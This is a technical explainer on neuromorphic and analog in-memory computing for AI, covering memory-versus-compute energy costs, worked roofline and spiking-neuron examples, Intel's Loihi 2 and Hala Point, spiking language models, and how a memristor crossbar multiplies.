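# Neuromorphic and in-memory computing as routes to advanced AI: speed, energy use and the distance to frontier training

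## Where AI hardware spends its time and energy

Neuromorphic and in-memory computing are approaches to chip design that put arithmetic and memory in the same place, or much closer together than in an ordinary computer. Both ideas are decades old, but they attract attention now because large AI models use a great deal of electricity, much of it for moving numbers between memory and processor. Advocates hope for chips that run these models on a fraction of the energy. Some also hope to train models on them, which is harder.

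The dominant AI chips are digital accelerators with dense blocks of arithmetic units that fetch data from separate memory. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the main example, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) share this basic design. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of AI-accelerator revenue. A rival has to beat these chips at something, so this section starts with what they do badly and what they already do well.

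### Fetching the weights

A neural network is mostly a stack of layers, and most of the work in a layer is a matrix-vector multiplication. The vector is the list of numbers the layer receives as input, and the matrix is a grid of weights, whose values come from training. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by the matching weight in one row of the grid and adds up the products. It repeats this for every row. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, and the chip uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per input vector.

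If the layer gets 100 vectors instead of one, they form a second matrix when placed side by side, and the job becomes a matrix-matrix multiplication. The weights are the same, but each now takes part in 200 operations. If fetching a weight takes a lot of time or energy, the second job is much more efficient per operation than the first.

Moving a model's weights from memory to the arithmetic units takes a lot of time and energy. The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM dies next to the processor in the same package. The processor die has its own memory, SRAM, which is faster and far smaller. NVIDIA's B200 has 192 GB of HBM, while its largest on-chip cache holds 126 MiB across two dies, according to *Joule is FLOP* (2026), a paper on the energy use of GPU programs. A model with 8 GB of weights is about 60 times the size of that cache. So every time the chip runs the model,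 it streams the weights in again, one tile at a time, from HBM through the cache to small memories beside the arithmetic units.

The design helps when the chip uses each tile many times before discarding it. Google's TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. Jouppi (2025), one of its designers, said in the talk *Architectures for the AI Era* that the chip reuses fetched data more than 100 times. With a single input vector, the chip can use each weight only once.

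The usual evidence that fetching data from memory takes much more energy than computing with it is a set of figures that the engineer Mark Horowitz presented in 2014. A floating-point operation took 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), and reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. These figures are for a 45 nm manufacturing process, which dates from the late 2000s, and for ordinary memory modules. People still quote them as if they described current hardware; Patel and Singh, for example, label a chart of them "modern process".

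Google's engineers updated the figures to 7 nm in a 2021 paper. Citing that paper, Lee and Bruck (2026) report in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* that a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ while ordinary DRAM stayed at about 1,300 pJ per access, a ratio of nearly 1,000. (Lee works at SK Hynix, a memory manufacturer.) But AI accelerators use HBM, which Lee and Bruck put at 250 to 450 pJ, lowering the ratio to between 190 and 340. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, summarises the Google paper as finding a 6.3-fold improvement in DRAM access, against only 1.3 to 2.4 times for SRAM. Better packaging has already closed part of the gap between memory and arithmetic.

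*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an energy model for language models on GPUs, uses component measurements of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip from 2020. A 16-bit operation in the A100's matrix unit takes 0.70 picojoules (pJ). Reading one byte takes about 13 pJ from the SRAM beside the unit, 38 pJ from the shared cache and 105 pJ from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Fetching one 16-bit weight from HBM therefore takes 210 pJ, 150 times the 1.4 pJ used by the multiplication and addition that follow.

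The memory itself uses only about 37 of those 105 pJ, and moving the data across the GPU uses the rest. Figures for memory devices alone are much lower because they leave out that movement. For example, *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.44 pJ per bit, or about 28 pJ per byte, for the newer HBM3e.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that 64-bit operations per second on NVIDIA GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, expect the gap to keep growing. Language models do not use 64-bit arithmetic, though, and the ratio of peak 16-bit arithmetic to memory bandwidth has not risen steadily. It is about 156 operations per byte for the A100, 296 for its successor, the H100, and 208 for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 GPU. NVIDIA has put much of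 its added arithmetic into narrower number formats, and Rubin does more than four times as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16.

### Prefill, decode and training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they answer a prompt in two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so each layer multiplies its weights by many vectors together. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it, so each layer multiplies its weights by only one vector per request. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as often compute-bound, meaning that it is limited by the arithmetic units, and decode as memory-bound, meaning that it is limited by memory.

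Operators mitigate this by decoding for many users in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves every request. Batching is a large part of why GPUs remain hard to beat.

It does not help with everything the chip has to fetch. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones through an operation called attention, which needs two sets of vectors, keys and values, for every earlier token. Software stores these in a KV cache so that the chip need not compute them again, and the chip then re-reads the whole cache at every decode step. For one request the size in bytes is

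2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

Patel and Singh calculate that the key-value cache for Meta's Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 537 MB for a context of about 4,000 tokens at 16 bits. At 128,000 tokens it reaches 17.2 GB, more than the model's weights at the same precision. Each request has its own cache, so a batch of 100 requests requires reading 100 caches.

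Training resembles prefill because the text exists in advance, so the accelerator can process every position of many sequences together. It works forwards to get predictions, then backwards to work out how to change each weight. Both passes consist mainly of matrix-matrix multiplications, in which each weight fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens.

*Joule is FLOP* breaks down the energy a B200 uses to multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices in 8-bit precision. Moving data took 17.9% of the energy with the default software and 12.6% with a better-tuned program. Even if memory access had used no energy, the total would have fallen by less than a fifth. Training and prefill spend most of their time and energy on operations of this kind, though training also has to pass data between chips and update the weights.

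A simulation by Karfakis and colleagues supports this. They modelled eight A100-class processors with DRAM stacked directly on top, running DeepSeek-V2-Lite under a cap of 250 W per chip. Without any improvement to the arithmetic circuits, decode throughput was 1.85 times that of a standard 400 W A100, and training throughput was 1.17 times. Nobody has built this chip, but if the result is roughly right, hardware whose main advantage is fast, low-energy access to memory helps decode much more than training.

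### A worked example

The standard way to tell which resource sets the pace is the roofline model. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the chip performs per byte fetched from memory. The attainable speed is then at most

min(peak compute, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

A chip's critical intensity is its peak compute divided by its memory bandwidth. When a workload performs fewer operations per byte moved than this, bandwidth limits its speed and extra arithmetic units would sit idle.

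A model with 8 billion parameters and 8-bit weights takes up 8 GB, which fits in the memory of one Rubin GPU. NVIDIA lists the chip with 288 GB of HBM, a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s and 17.5 PFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) at 8 bits. Dividing the operations per second by the bandwidth gives a critical intensity of about 911 operations per byte.

At batch 1, each decode step fetches 8 GB of weights, which takes 0.42 milliseconds, and performs 16 billion operations, two per weight, which take about a microsecond. The arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte, so the roofline limit is 38 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of the peak. At batch 100, the fetch takes the same time but serves 100 tokens, which raises the intensity to 200 operations per byte and the limit to 22% of the peak. Counting only weight traffic, the arithmetic units would become the bottleneck at a batch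 of about 456.

If each of the 100 requests has about 4,000 tokens of context and the model has the dimensions of Llama-3 8B, reading the KV caches adds 54 GB of memory traffic to every step.

| Decode step on one Rubin GPU | Data fetched | Fetch time | Arithmetic time | Operations per byte | Upper bound, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1, weights only | 8 GB | 0.42 ms | 0.001 ms | 2 | 2,400 |
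| Batch 100, weights only | 8 GB | 0.42 ms | 0.09 ms | 200 | 240,000 |
| Batch 100, weights and 16-bit KV caches | 62 GB | 3.2 ms | 0.09 ms | 26 | 31,000 |

(The arithmetic columns count only operations on the weights. Attention adds some more.)

Batching nearly eliminates the time and energy needed per request to fetch weights, but it doesn't reduce what is needed to fetch key-value caches. A device that stores fixed weights and multiplies by them in place doesn't reduce it either, because the caches are different for every request and grow with every token.

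Real systems fall short of these ceilings. For instance, Karfakis and colleagues assume that each separate GPU program takes at least 5 microseconds on an A100, so about 80 run in a row would alone fill 0.42 milliseconds. Specifications also change. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces an earlier table that gave Rubin 22 TB/s, which would cut the fetch to 0.36 milliseconds. NVIDIA also lists 50 PFLOPS for the chip, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip can skip some of the numbers because they are zero.

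### How to measure efficiency

Runs that take about the same time can use very different amounts of energy. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs whose durations were within 10% of each other but whose energy use per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6. They calculate energy by multiplying the number of operations or bytes at each component by the energy per operation or byte, summing the results, and adding the chip's idle power multiplied by the run's duration. The idle-power term includes the time a chip spends waiting for memory.

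The most common measure of efficiency in chip papers is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, this equals operations per picojoule. A TOPS/W figure means little without the numerical precision of the operations. For example, NVIDIA lists peak speeds at several precisions for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Dividing them by the power gives 1.6 TOPS/W at 16 bits, 7 at 8 bits, 14 at 4 bits and 20 at 4 bits with sparsity, all on the same hardware. Actual performance can be far lower than these peaks, as in the batch-1 example above, which reaches a five-hundredth of its peak.

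Energy per token, in joules, is closer to what an operator pays for. Using energy figures for the A100's components, and with the arithmetic done at 16 bits, fetching the example's 8 GB of weights takes 0.84 joules, while the useful arithmetic takes 0.011. At batch 100, the fetch falls to 0.008 joules per token, the arithmetic stays at 0.011, and reading each request's own cache adds 0.056. These figures leave out idle power, traffic within the chip, and the padding that occurs with small batches, when the matrix units fill the unused part of their fixed-size blocks with zeros. In Llama-3.1-8B decode on an A100, Karfakis and colleagues found up to 64 times as many operations issued as useful ones. The padding took up to a fifth of the energy that the chip's activity used.

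An energy-per-token figure therefore needs to specify the model, batch size, context length and which tokens it counts. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), a method for estimating inference energy, includes one measure that divides a request's energy by the total number of prompt and output tokens. For a 4,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the result is 1/41 of the figure obtained by dividing by output tokens alone.

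Finally, a power figure depends on the system boundary, meaning the hardware it includes, which may be one array, a chip, a card, a server or a whole rack. Karfakis and colleagues read the GPU's own energy counter, which misses the separate switch chips that connect several GPUs. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the same kind of counter. NVIDIA's data-centre figure is equivalent to 2,500 watts per GPU because it includes host processors, networking and the rest of the site, whereas the power limit of a B200 board is about 1,000 watts. A laboratory result for a single memory array covers far less hardware, so its TOPS/W is not comparable with that of a complete GPU.

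### Three families of alternatives

The alternatives differ in where the arithmetic happens and in whether it is digital. A neuromorphic chip spreads arithmetic over many small cores, each with its own local memory, which compute and communicate only when an event arrives. Most such chips are digital, though some use analog circuits. Many run spiking neural networks, whose units keep a state over time and send discrete pulses instead of continuous values. In-memory computing covers designs that do arithmetic where the data are, and it can be analog or digital. In the analog kind, the memory cells do the multiplying. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout, a grid called a crossbar, often built from memristors, devices that keep the resistance a circuit sets. Each cell's conductance represents a weight. Voltages on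 the rows drive currents through the cells, and the currents add up along the columns. Converters at the edges translate between digital numbers and analog signals. The digital kind keeps ordinary logic circuits but places them closer to the data. Ma and Patterson call it processing-in-memory (PIM) when the logic is on the same die as the memory, and processing-near-memory (PNM) when it is on a separate die beside the memory or in a stack with it.

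## The case for event-driven, brain-inspired chips

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Designers of neuromorphic chips take this as evidence that AI could use far less energy than it does now, and they try to copy the features that make the brain efficient. The field goes back to Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, who coined the word "neuromorphic" in the late 1980s. Mead noticed that a transistor run at very low currents follows the same kind of exponential law as the channels that let ions through a nerve cell's membrane. He and his students built analog circuits from such transistors to imitate the retina and the inner ear.

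Most of the large systems since then have been digital. Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester built SpiNNaker, a machine with a million small processor cores that simulates neurons in real time. A group in Dresden has developed a successor, SpiNNaker 2, which is also designed for machine learning. Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip runs both spiking and conventional networks. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, converts language models into spiking form and describes the work as groundwork for "neuromorphic general intelligence".

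Intel has the best-known programme. Peddie (2026), in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture, possibly neuromorphic, with the brain's power use of 20 watts as the benchmark. According to El Financiero's *Intel quiere el 'santo grial' de la computación* (2026), Tan has also announced a partnership with Echo Neural Technologies, a company founded by a neurosurgeon, to train speech-processing algorithms directly on recordings of brain activity.

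Advocates attribute the brain's low power use mainly to two features. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, stores the connection's strength, or weight, and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. Neurons are also silent most of the time, so most synapses are inactive at any given moment.

### What the brain's 20 watts can show

Comparing the brain's efficiency with a chip's requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and estimates vary enormously. Joe Carlsmith surveyed them in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One common method assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. If each event requires 1 to 100 floating-point operations,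 a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, but he didn't rule out much higher figures.

Dividing estimates of the brain's computing speed by its power use of 20 watts gives between 0.5 and 5,000 TOPS/W, with 50 TOPS/W for the estimate of 10^15 operations per second. NVIDIA's Rubin data centre has a peak of about 7 TOPS/W at 8 bits. Depending on the estimate, the brain could therefore be anywhere from 14 times less efficient than current hardware to 700 times more efficient. This comparison ignores differences in numerical precision.

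Tan's comparison is with AI racks, which draw thousands of times more power than a brain. But a rack serves many people at once. If one Rubin GPU decodes for 100 users, NVIDIA's site-wide figure of 2,500 watts per GPU comes to 25 watts per user. (The model in that example has 8 billion parameters and is no match for a person, so this doesn't show that GPUs have caught up with the brain either.)

The brain proves that general intelligence can run on very little power, but it is much weaker evidence that spikes are the reason. The brain also has dense three-dimensional wiring and components that work about a million times more slowly than transistors, and neuromorphic chips copy neither. The case for the chips must therefore be based on how they work and what they have done.

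### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The most common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has a single number as its state, the membrane potential, which rises with input and leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Xu and colleagues write the update at time step t in three lines, slightly simplified here:

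U[t] = H[t−1] + I[t]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

H[t] = β × U[t] × (1 − S[t]) + V × S[t]

I is the total weighted input, U the potential after adding it, S the output, and H the potential carried over to the next step. The threshold is θ, the leak factor β is below 1, and V is the value to which the neuron resets. With θ = 1, β = 0.8 and V = 0, five steps might go like this:

| Step | Input I | Potential U | Spike S | Carried over H |
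|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |

The inputs at steps 1 and 2 add up to 1.0, but the neuron doesn't fire until step 4 because some of the potential leaks away in between. The receiving neurons do nothing at the four steps without a spike. At step 4, each of them adds its connection weight to its potential. This requires no multiplication because a spike always has a value of 1.

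### Event-driven cores

On a neuromorphic chip, each neuron has a fixed place in one core, and that core's memory holds the neuron's incoming weights and current state. If the whole network fits on the chip, no weights have to be fetched from off-chip memory.

In *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators*, Yik, Gallego Gomez and colleagues (2025) measured three such chips: Intel's Loihi 2, BrainChip's AKD1000 and SynSense's Speck. On Loihi 2 and the AKD1000, all cores work in step. For each message that has arrived from another core, a core fetches the weights connecting the sending neuron to its own neurons, multiplies them by the message's value, and adds the products to running totals. It then updates its neurons and sends a message for each one whose output isn't zero. Routers on the chip carry these messages to the cores that hold the next layer,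 and the next timestep begins when every core has finished. Speck has no common timestep, and its cores sit idle until input arrives.

On Loihi 2, a message can also be a graded spike, which carries an integer instead of just a 1, so the chip can run fairly conventional networks and still skip their zeros. It can also run sigma-delta neurons, which send a message only when their output has changed by more than a set amount. Consecutive video frames are very similar, so in a network that processes video, most of these neurons send nothing in most timesteps.

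Ideally, if a fraction r of the activations (the neurons' outputs) is zero, the work falls to 1 − r of what it was. Zero weights save work too. Suppose that each of N neurons connects to each of N neurons in the next layer. The number of weight operations is then

m × w × N²,

where m = 1 − r is the share of neurons that send a message and w is the share of weights that aren't zero. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the dense calculation takes 4.2 million operations. With m and w both at 0.1, it takes 42,000, or 1% as many.

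The work of updating the neurons doesn't fall in the same way. The chip can skip a neuron's update only if that neuron receives no messages, which happens with probability (1 − w)^(mN). In this example, that probability is less than one in a billion, so the chip still has to update all 2,048 neurons.

Measurements by Yik and colleagues are consistent with this. On Loihi 2 and AKD1000, running time fell linearly as the share of zero activations rose, provided the zeros were spread evenly across the layers. When they were spread unevenly, the busiest core delayed all the others, and total sparsity predicted speed poorly. On Loihi 2, running time also stopped falling once neuron updates became the bottleneck. Zero weights saved no time in the convolutional networks on these two chips, probably because each message needs only a few weights there and decoding a compressed format takes as much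 time as it saves. In a network with fully connected layers, zero weights helped about as much as zero activations did.

Message traffic could also become a problem for large models. In the same paper's analytical model, doubling layer width requires four times as many cores once the cores' memory is full. Twice as many messages must then reach four times as many cores, so traffic grows eightfold. The measurements covered only single chips, where layers are narrow by the standards of language models.

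### Loihi 2 and Hala Point

Intel's overview of its research programme, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, lists Loihi 2 as the company's second-generation chip and names no successor. Some websites describe a Loihi 3, but those accounts are best treated as unconfirmed.

Hala Point, Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, is a research prototype that Intel announced in 2024 and delivered to Sandia National Laboratories. It has 1,152 chips and 140,544 cores in a box the size of a microwave oven, and supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its maximum power is 2,600 watts, about what NVIDIA budgets per Rubin GPU when the rest of the data centre's power is included. Intel compares its neuron count to an owl's brain, but a count of simplified neurons is a poor measure of what a system can do.

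Its memory bandwidth is more impressive. Every core reads from its own memory, so the total is 16 petabytes per second, over 800 times that of a Rubin GPU. The cores can exchange 3.5 petabytes per second in total, but the links between chips carry only 5 terabytes per second, 700 times less, so a network runs well only if most of its messages stay within chips.

Intel also says that Hala Point can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second and exceeds 15 TOPS/W at 8 bits, which it describes as matching or beating GPU systems. According to a footnote, the test fed random noise into a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each, in which one weight in ten was nonzero and one neuron in ten was active.

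The operation count almost certainly includes multiplications by zero that the chips skip. Intel separately reports a rate of 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. Even if each counts as a multiplication and an addition, that is 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, a twenty-sixth of the headline figure. Only about 1% of the dense operations in the test network are needed, so 15 TOPS/W would correspond to 0.15 TOPS/W for the work the chips actually do. Counting skipped work is fair when a sparse network is as accurate as the dense one it replaces. But the test network processes noise and has no accuracy to preserve, so the test shows what the hardware could do with a suitable network, not that a useful one exists.

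Intel's stronger argument is that Hala Point doesn't need to process inputs in batches. At a batch size of 1, a Rubin GPU is limited to 38 trillion operations per second, or 0.015 TOPS/W at the site-wide figure of 2,500 watts. Hala Point achieves 0.15 TOPS/W, ten times as much, even without counting the operations it skips because of zeros, although its power figure covers less equipment.

But the test network also suits Hala Point because it can process a steady stream of inputs. Each layer passes its output on at the next timestep, so an input takes thousands of timesteps to reach the last layer, and the cores are all busy only if a new input enters at every step. A camera or microphone can supply inputs at that rate. A language model answering a single request has to finish each token before starting the next, so most of its layers would be idle at any moment.

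### Results on small streaming tasks

The best measured results come from small networks that process data as it arrives. Intel reports that its neuromorphic chips use up to 100 times less energy and run up to 50 times faster than conventional processors, including GPUs. Three papers with Intel researchers among their authors contain more specific comparisons.

Meyer and colleagues compared Loihi 2 with NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module for devices such as robots, using a network that reads images one pixel at a time (*A Diagonal Structured State Space Model on Loihi 2 for Efficient Streaming Sequence Processing*, 2024). Pierro and colleagues removed noise from speech (*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*, 2025). Hajizada and colleagues tested continual learning, in which a system learns new categories from a few examples without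 forgetting the old ones (*Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, 2025).

| Task on Loihi 2 | Baseline | Times faster | Times less energy | Times less power (energy ratio ÷ speed ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel image recognition (Meyer) | Same kind of model on a Jetson Orin Nano, one input at a time | 75 | 1,000 | 13 |
| Speech denoising (Pierro) | Dense model on an edge GPU | 42 | 149 | 3.5 |
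| Continual learning of objects (Hajizada) | Best alternative method on an edge GPU | 70 | 5,600 | 80 |

Much of the energy saving in the first two rows comes from finishing sooner, since start-up delays and idle arithmetic units slow a GPU badly on jobs this small. Meyer and colleagues found that the Jetson did better than Loihi 2 when it could process its inputs in batches. The speech comparison also used a sparse model on Loihi 2 and a dense one on the GPU, so part of its gain comes from the model. Getting data onto the chip can also be a bottleneck. Yik and colleagues avoided this by loading their inputs into Loihi 2's cores in advance, which a device in the field can't do.

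Still, these margins are very large, and they matter for hardware that has to react to a sensor immediately on little power. Speck is one such chip. Xu and colleagues cite a power draw of 0.42 milliwatts at rest and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks.

Intel hopes to extend the continual-learning result to language models, and suggests that continuous learning could save gigawatt-hours by making periodic retraining unnecessary. This is still a projection, because in the experiment behind the table's last row a system learned to recognise objects, which is very different from updating a language model with new knowledge.

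### How to build a spiking language model

Spiking networks are awkward to train directly because a spike is all or nothing. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but a small change in a neuron's potential usually doesn't change whether it spikes, so the calculated slope is zero. The standard fix, called a surrogate gradient, keeps the spikes when the network makes a prediction but substitutes a smooth curve for the neuron's response when calculating how to adjust the weights.

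Another approach is to convert a trained conventional network into a spiking one. Many conventional neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. An integrate-and-fire neuron can imitate this by firing at a rate proportional to the ReLU's output. But if a neuron can fire at most once per step, ten steps can distinguish only eleven values, so accurate conversion needs many steps, which makes the network slow.

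Balaji, Madireddy and Balaprakash (2025), in *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks*, combined the two methods on GPT-2 language models, which date from 2019. They converted the feed-forward layers by scaling each layer's weights so that its largest output corresponded to the highest firing rate. They replaced the attention blocks with a spiking version, then used surrogate gradients to bring its attention scores closer to those of the original. They estimate that the spiking version of attention uses 65 to 85% less energy, but this estimate excludes the rest of the model.

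The largest spiking language models use spike coding, which turns each activation into an integer and the integer into a train of spikes. In the simplest code, the value 7 becomes seven spikes. A 4-bit number can be as large as 15, so this code needs 15 steps. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 7.5 spikes per value in one group of layers in Meta's LLaMA2-7B. Their own model, SDLLM, allows spikes of −1 as well as 1 and places zero in the middle of the range, where most activations are. This cuts the train to 8 steps and the average to 1.8 spikes.

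The same research group went further in a model that handles images as well as text. *SpikeMLLM* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the spikes at successive steps the values 1, 2 and 4, so a 4-bit number needs only three steps plus a sign. The value 5 is a spike at the first and third steps. This is the number's binary form sent one digit at a time, and conventional digital chips can calculate that way too. Little of the brain's way of working seems to remain except skipping zeros.

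### Estimated savings

Most published energy figures for spiking language models are estimates, calculated by counting operations and multiplying by an assumed energy for each. Few are measurements on a neuromorphic chip, though researchers have run a language model on Loihi 2.

Xu and colleagues say that SpikeLLM, an earlier spiking model, uses 7 times as much energy as SDLLM. By their count, SpikeLLM performs 1.4 times as many operations. The remaining factor of 5.1 comes from their assumption that each SpikeLLM operation, a multiplication and an addition, uses 4.6 picojoules, while each SDLLM operation, an addition alone, uses 0.9. Both energy figures are for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in a 45 nm process, although the models have 4-bit weights.

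With 16 steps instead of 8, SDLLM is more accurate and performs 1.8 times as many operations as QuaRot, a conventional 4-bit version of the same LLaMA2-7B model. Its estimated energy use is still 2.9 times lower because of the energies assumed for each operation.

The estimate omits the energy used to fetch weights, which may matter more than these constants. On an A100 at batch 1, fetching 8 GB of weights takes about 75 times as much energy as the useful arithmetic. A neuromorphic chip that holds the whole model in local memory would avoid most of that energy use, but the saving would come from where the weights are stored, so its size can't be calculated by counting additions. Xu and colleagues do describe their figures as theoretical and meant for qualitative comparison.

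SpikeMLLM comes closer to hardware by presenting a custom circuit, for which it reports 9 times the throughput and 26 times the power efficiency of a GPU. However, the circuit is still a register-transfer-level design, a detailed description from which engineers could make a chip. The GPU also ran at 16 bits while the spikes encode 4-bit values, so any accelerator that switched to narrower numbers could get part of the gain.

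### Can language models be made sparse?

A serious objection to event-driven hardware is that it saves little when most activations are nonzero, as they are in most language models. Advocates reply that training can make activations sparse, and that nobody has had much reason to do this because GPUs gain little from scattered zeros.

This works on small networks. Yik and colleagues retrained an image classifier for AKD1000 with a penalty on nonzero activations. The retrained classifier ran 4.29 times faster and used 4.36 times less energy than the ordinarily trained version on the same chip, with no loss of accuracy. On Speck, the equivalent change cut energy by a third and left speed about the same. They also adjusted the neurons' thresholds in a Loihi 2 network that steers a car from video, to spread the zeros more evenly. That network ran 2.23 times faster, although the number of messages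 fell by only a fifth.

With language models, the loss of accuracy has been larger so far. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B to set more of its activations to zero. In the layers that produce attention's queries, keys and values, the share of steps with a spike fell from 0.22 to 0.10, and the number of operations fell by a factor of 2.2. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests dropped from 66.4% to 60.4%, compared with 70.4% for the original model.

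They fine-tuned on only about 10 million tokens, however, which is very little for a language model. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, whose method they adapted, had better results in *ReLU Strikes Back* (2024). Switching language models to ReLU cut the computation for inference by up to a factor of three with little loss in quality. So I would not assume that sparsity in general causes a six-point drop.

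## The case for analog computing inside memory

Event-driven chips save energy only when a network has many zeros to skip, but analog in-memory computing doesn't depend on zeros. An analog array performs every multiplication in a dense layer at the same time, inside the memory cells that hold the weights. Much of the case for this approach comes from IBM, whose laboratories in Europe, the United States and Japan have built several analog chips. In a talk on this work, *Deep Neural Network Inference with Analog In-Memory Computing*, Le Gallo (2025) asked whether engineers could build an accelerator whose weights never leave their cells.

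### How a crossbar multiplies

The arithmetic comes from two laws of electrical circuits. By Ohm's law, the current through a memory cell is its conductance times the voltage across it. (Conductance is the inverse of resistance, and its unit is the siemens.) If the conductance represents a weight and the voltage represents an input, the current represents their product. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it, so cells that share a wire add up their currents. The current at the bottom of column j is

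I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + … + G_Nj × V_N,

where G is a cell's conductance and V is the voltage on its row. This is one output of a matrix-vector multiplication. Every column computes its own output from the same row voltages, so an array with N rows and N columns performs N² multiplications in a single read.

The chip first has to write the weights into its memory cells. It sends a cell a pulse, measures the conductance, and repeats until the conductance is close enough to the target. This is slow, but the weights can then stay in place for as long as the chip runs the same model.

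The inputs arrive as digital numbers, which a converter can represent by the height of a voltage or the length of a pulse. When it uses pulse length, the total charge collected at the bottom of the column represents the result. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and the memory manufacturer Micron that can use both methods. It splits an 8-bit input into a series of pulses, starting with the most significant bit, and each pulse has to count half as much as the one before. The circuit can do this by halving the pulse's length, lowering its voltage or giving it less weight when counting the output.

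At the other end of the column, the current fills small capacitors, and a counter records how many times they fill up. When a pulse ends, a capacitor is usually partly full. If the circuit discards this charge, it loses a fraction of a count each time. Narayanan and colleagues found that carrying the charge over to the next pulse clearly reduced the error.

A conductance can't be negative, so a signed weight needs a pair of cells in two neighbouring columns. A positive weight is stored in the first cell and a negative one in the second, and the other cell is set to its lowest conductance. The chip then subtracts the second column's total from the first column's. The IBM–Micron prototype also pairs its rows to allow negative inputs, so it uses four cells per weight.

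Conversion can take more energy than the analog arithmetic, as Ulmann and colleagues point out, so designers want each conversion to serve many multiplications. An array of 256 by 256 weights performs 65,536 multiplications with 256 input conversions and at least 256 output conversions, or up to 128 multiplications per conversion. Doubling both sides of the array doubles that number. But a larger array has longer wires with more resistance, so less of the voltage reaches the far cells, and its output converters have to distinguish more possible values.

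### A 2-by-2 example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = 0.8 × x₁ − 0.4 × x₂

y₂ = −0.2 × x₁ + 0.6 × x₂

If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the outputs should be 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose a conductance of 25 microsiemens (µS) represents a weight of 1, and 0.2 volts represents an input of 1. The first row then gets 0.2 volts, the second gets 0.1 volts, and a product of 1 appears as a current of 5 microamps (µA). Suppose also that the converters measure current in steps of 0.25 µA.

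Now suppose two cells have small write errors. The one that should be at 20 µS is at 18 µS, and the one that should be at 5 µS is at 7 µS.

| Column | Cell on row 1 | Cell on row 2 | Correct current | Correct count | Current with errors | Count with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1, plus | 20 µS | 0 | 4.0 µA | 16 | 3.6 µA | 14 |
| Output 1, minus | 0 | 10 µS | 1.0 µA | 4 | 1.0 µA | 4 |
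| Output 2, plus | 0 | 15 µS | 1.5 µA | 6 | 1.5 µA | 6 |
| Output 2, minus | 5 µS | 0 | 1.0 µA | 4 | 1.4 µA | 6 |

Each count is worth 0.05. The errors reduce the differences from 12 and 2 counts to 10 and 0, which changes the outputs from the correct 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.

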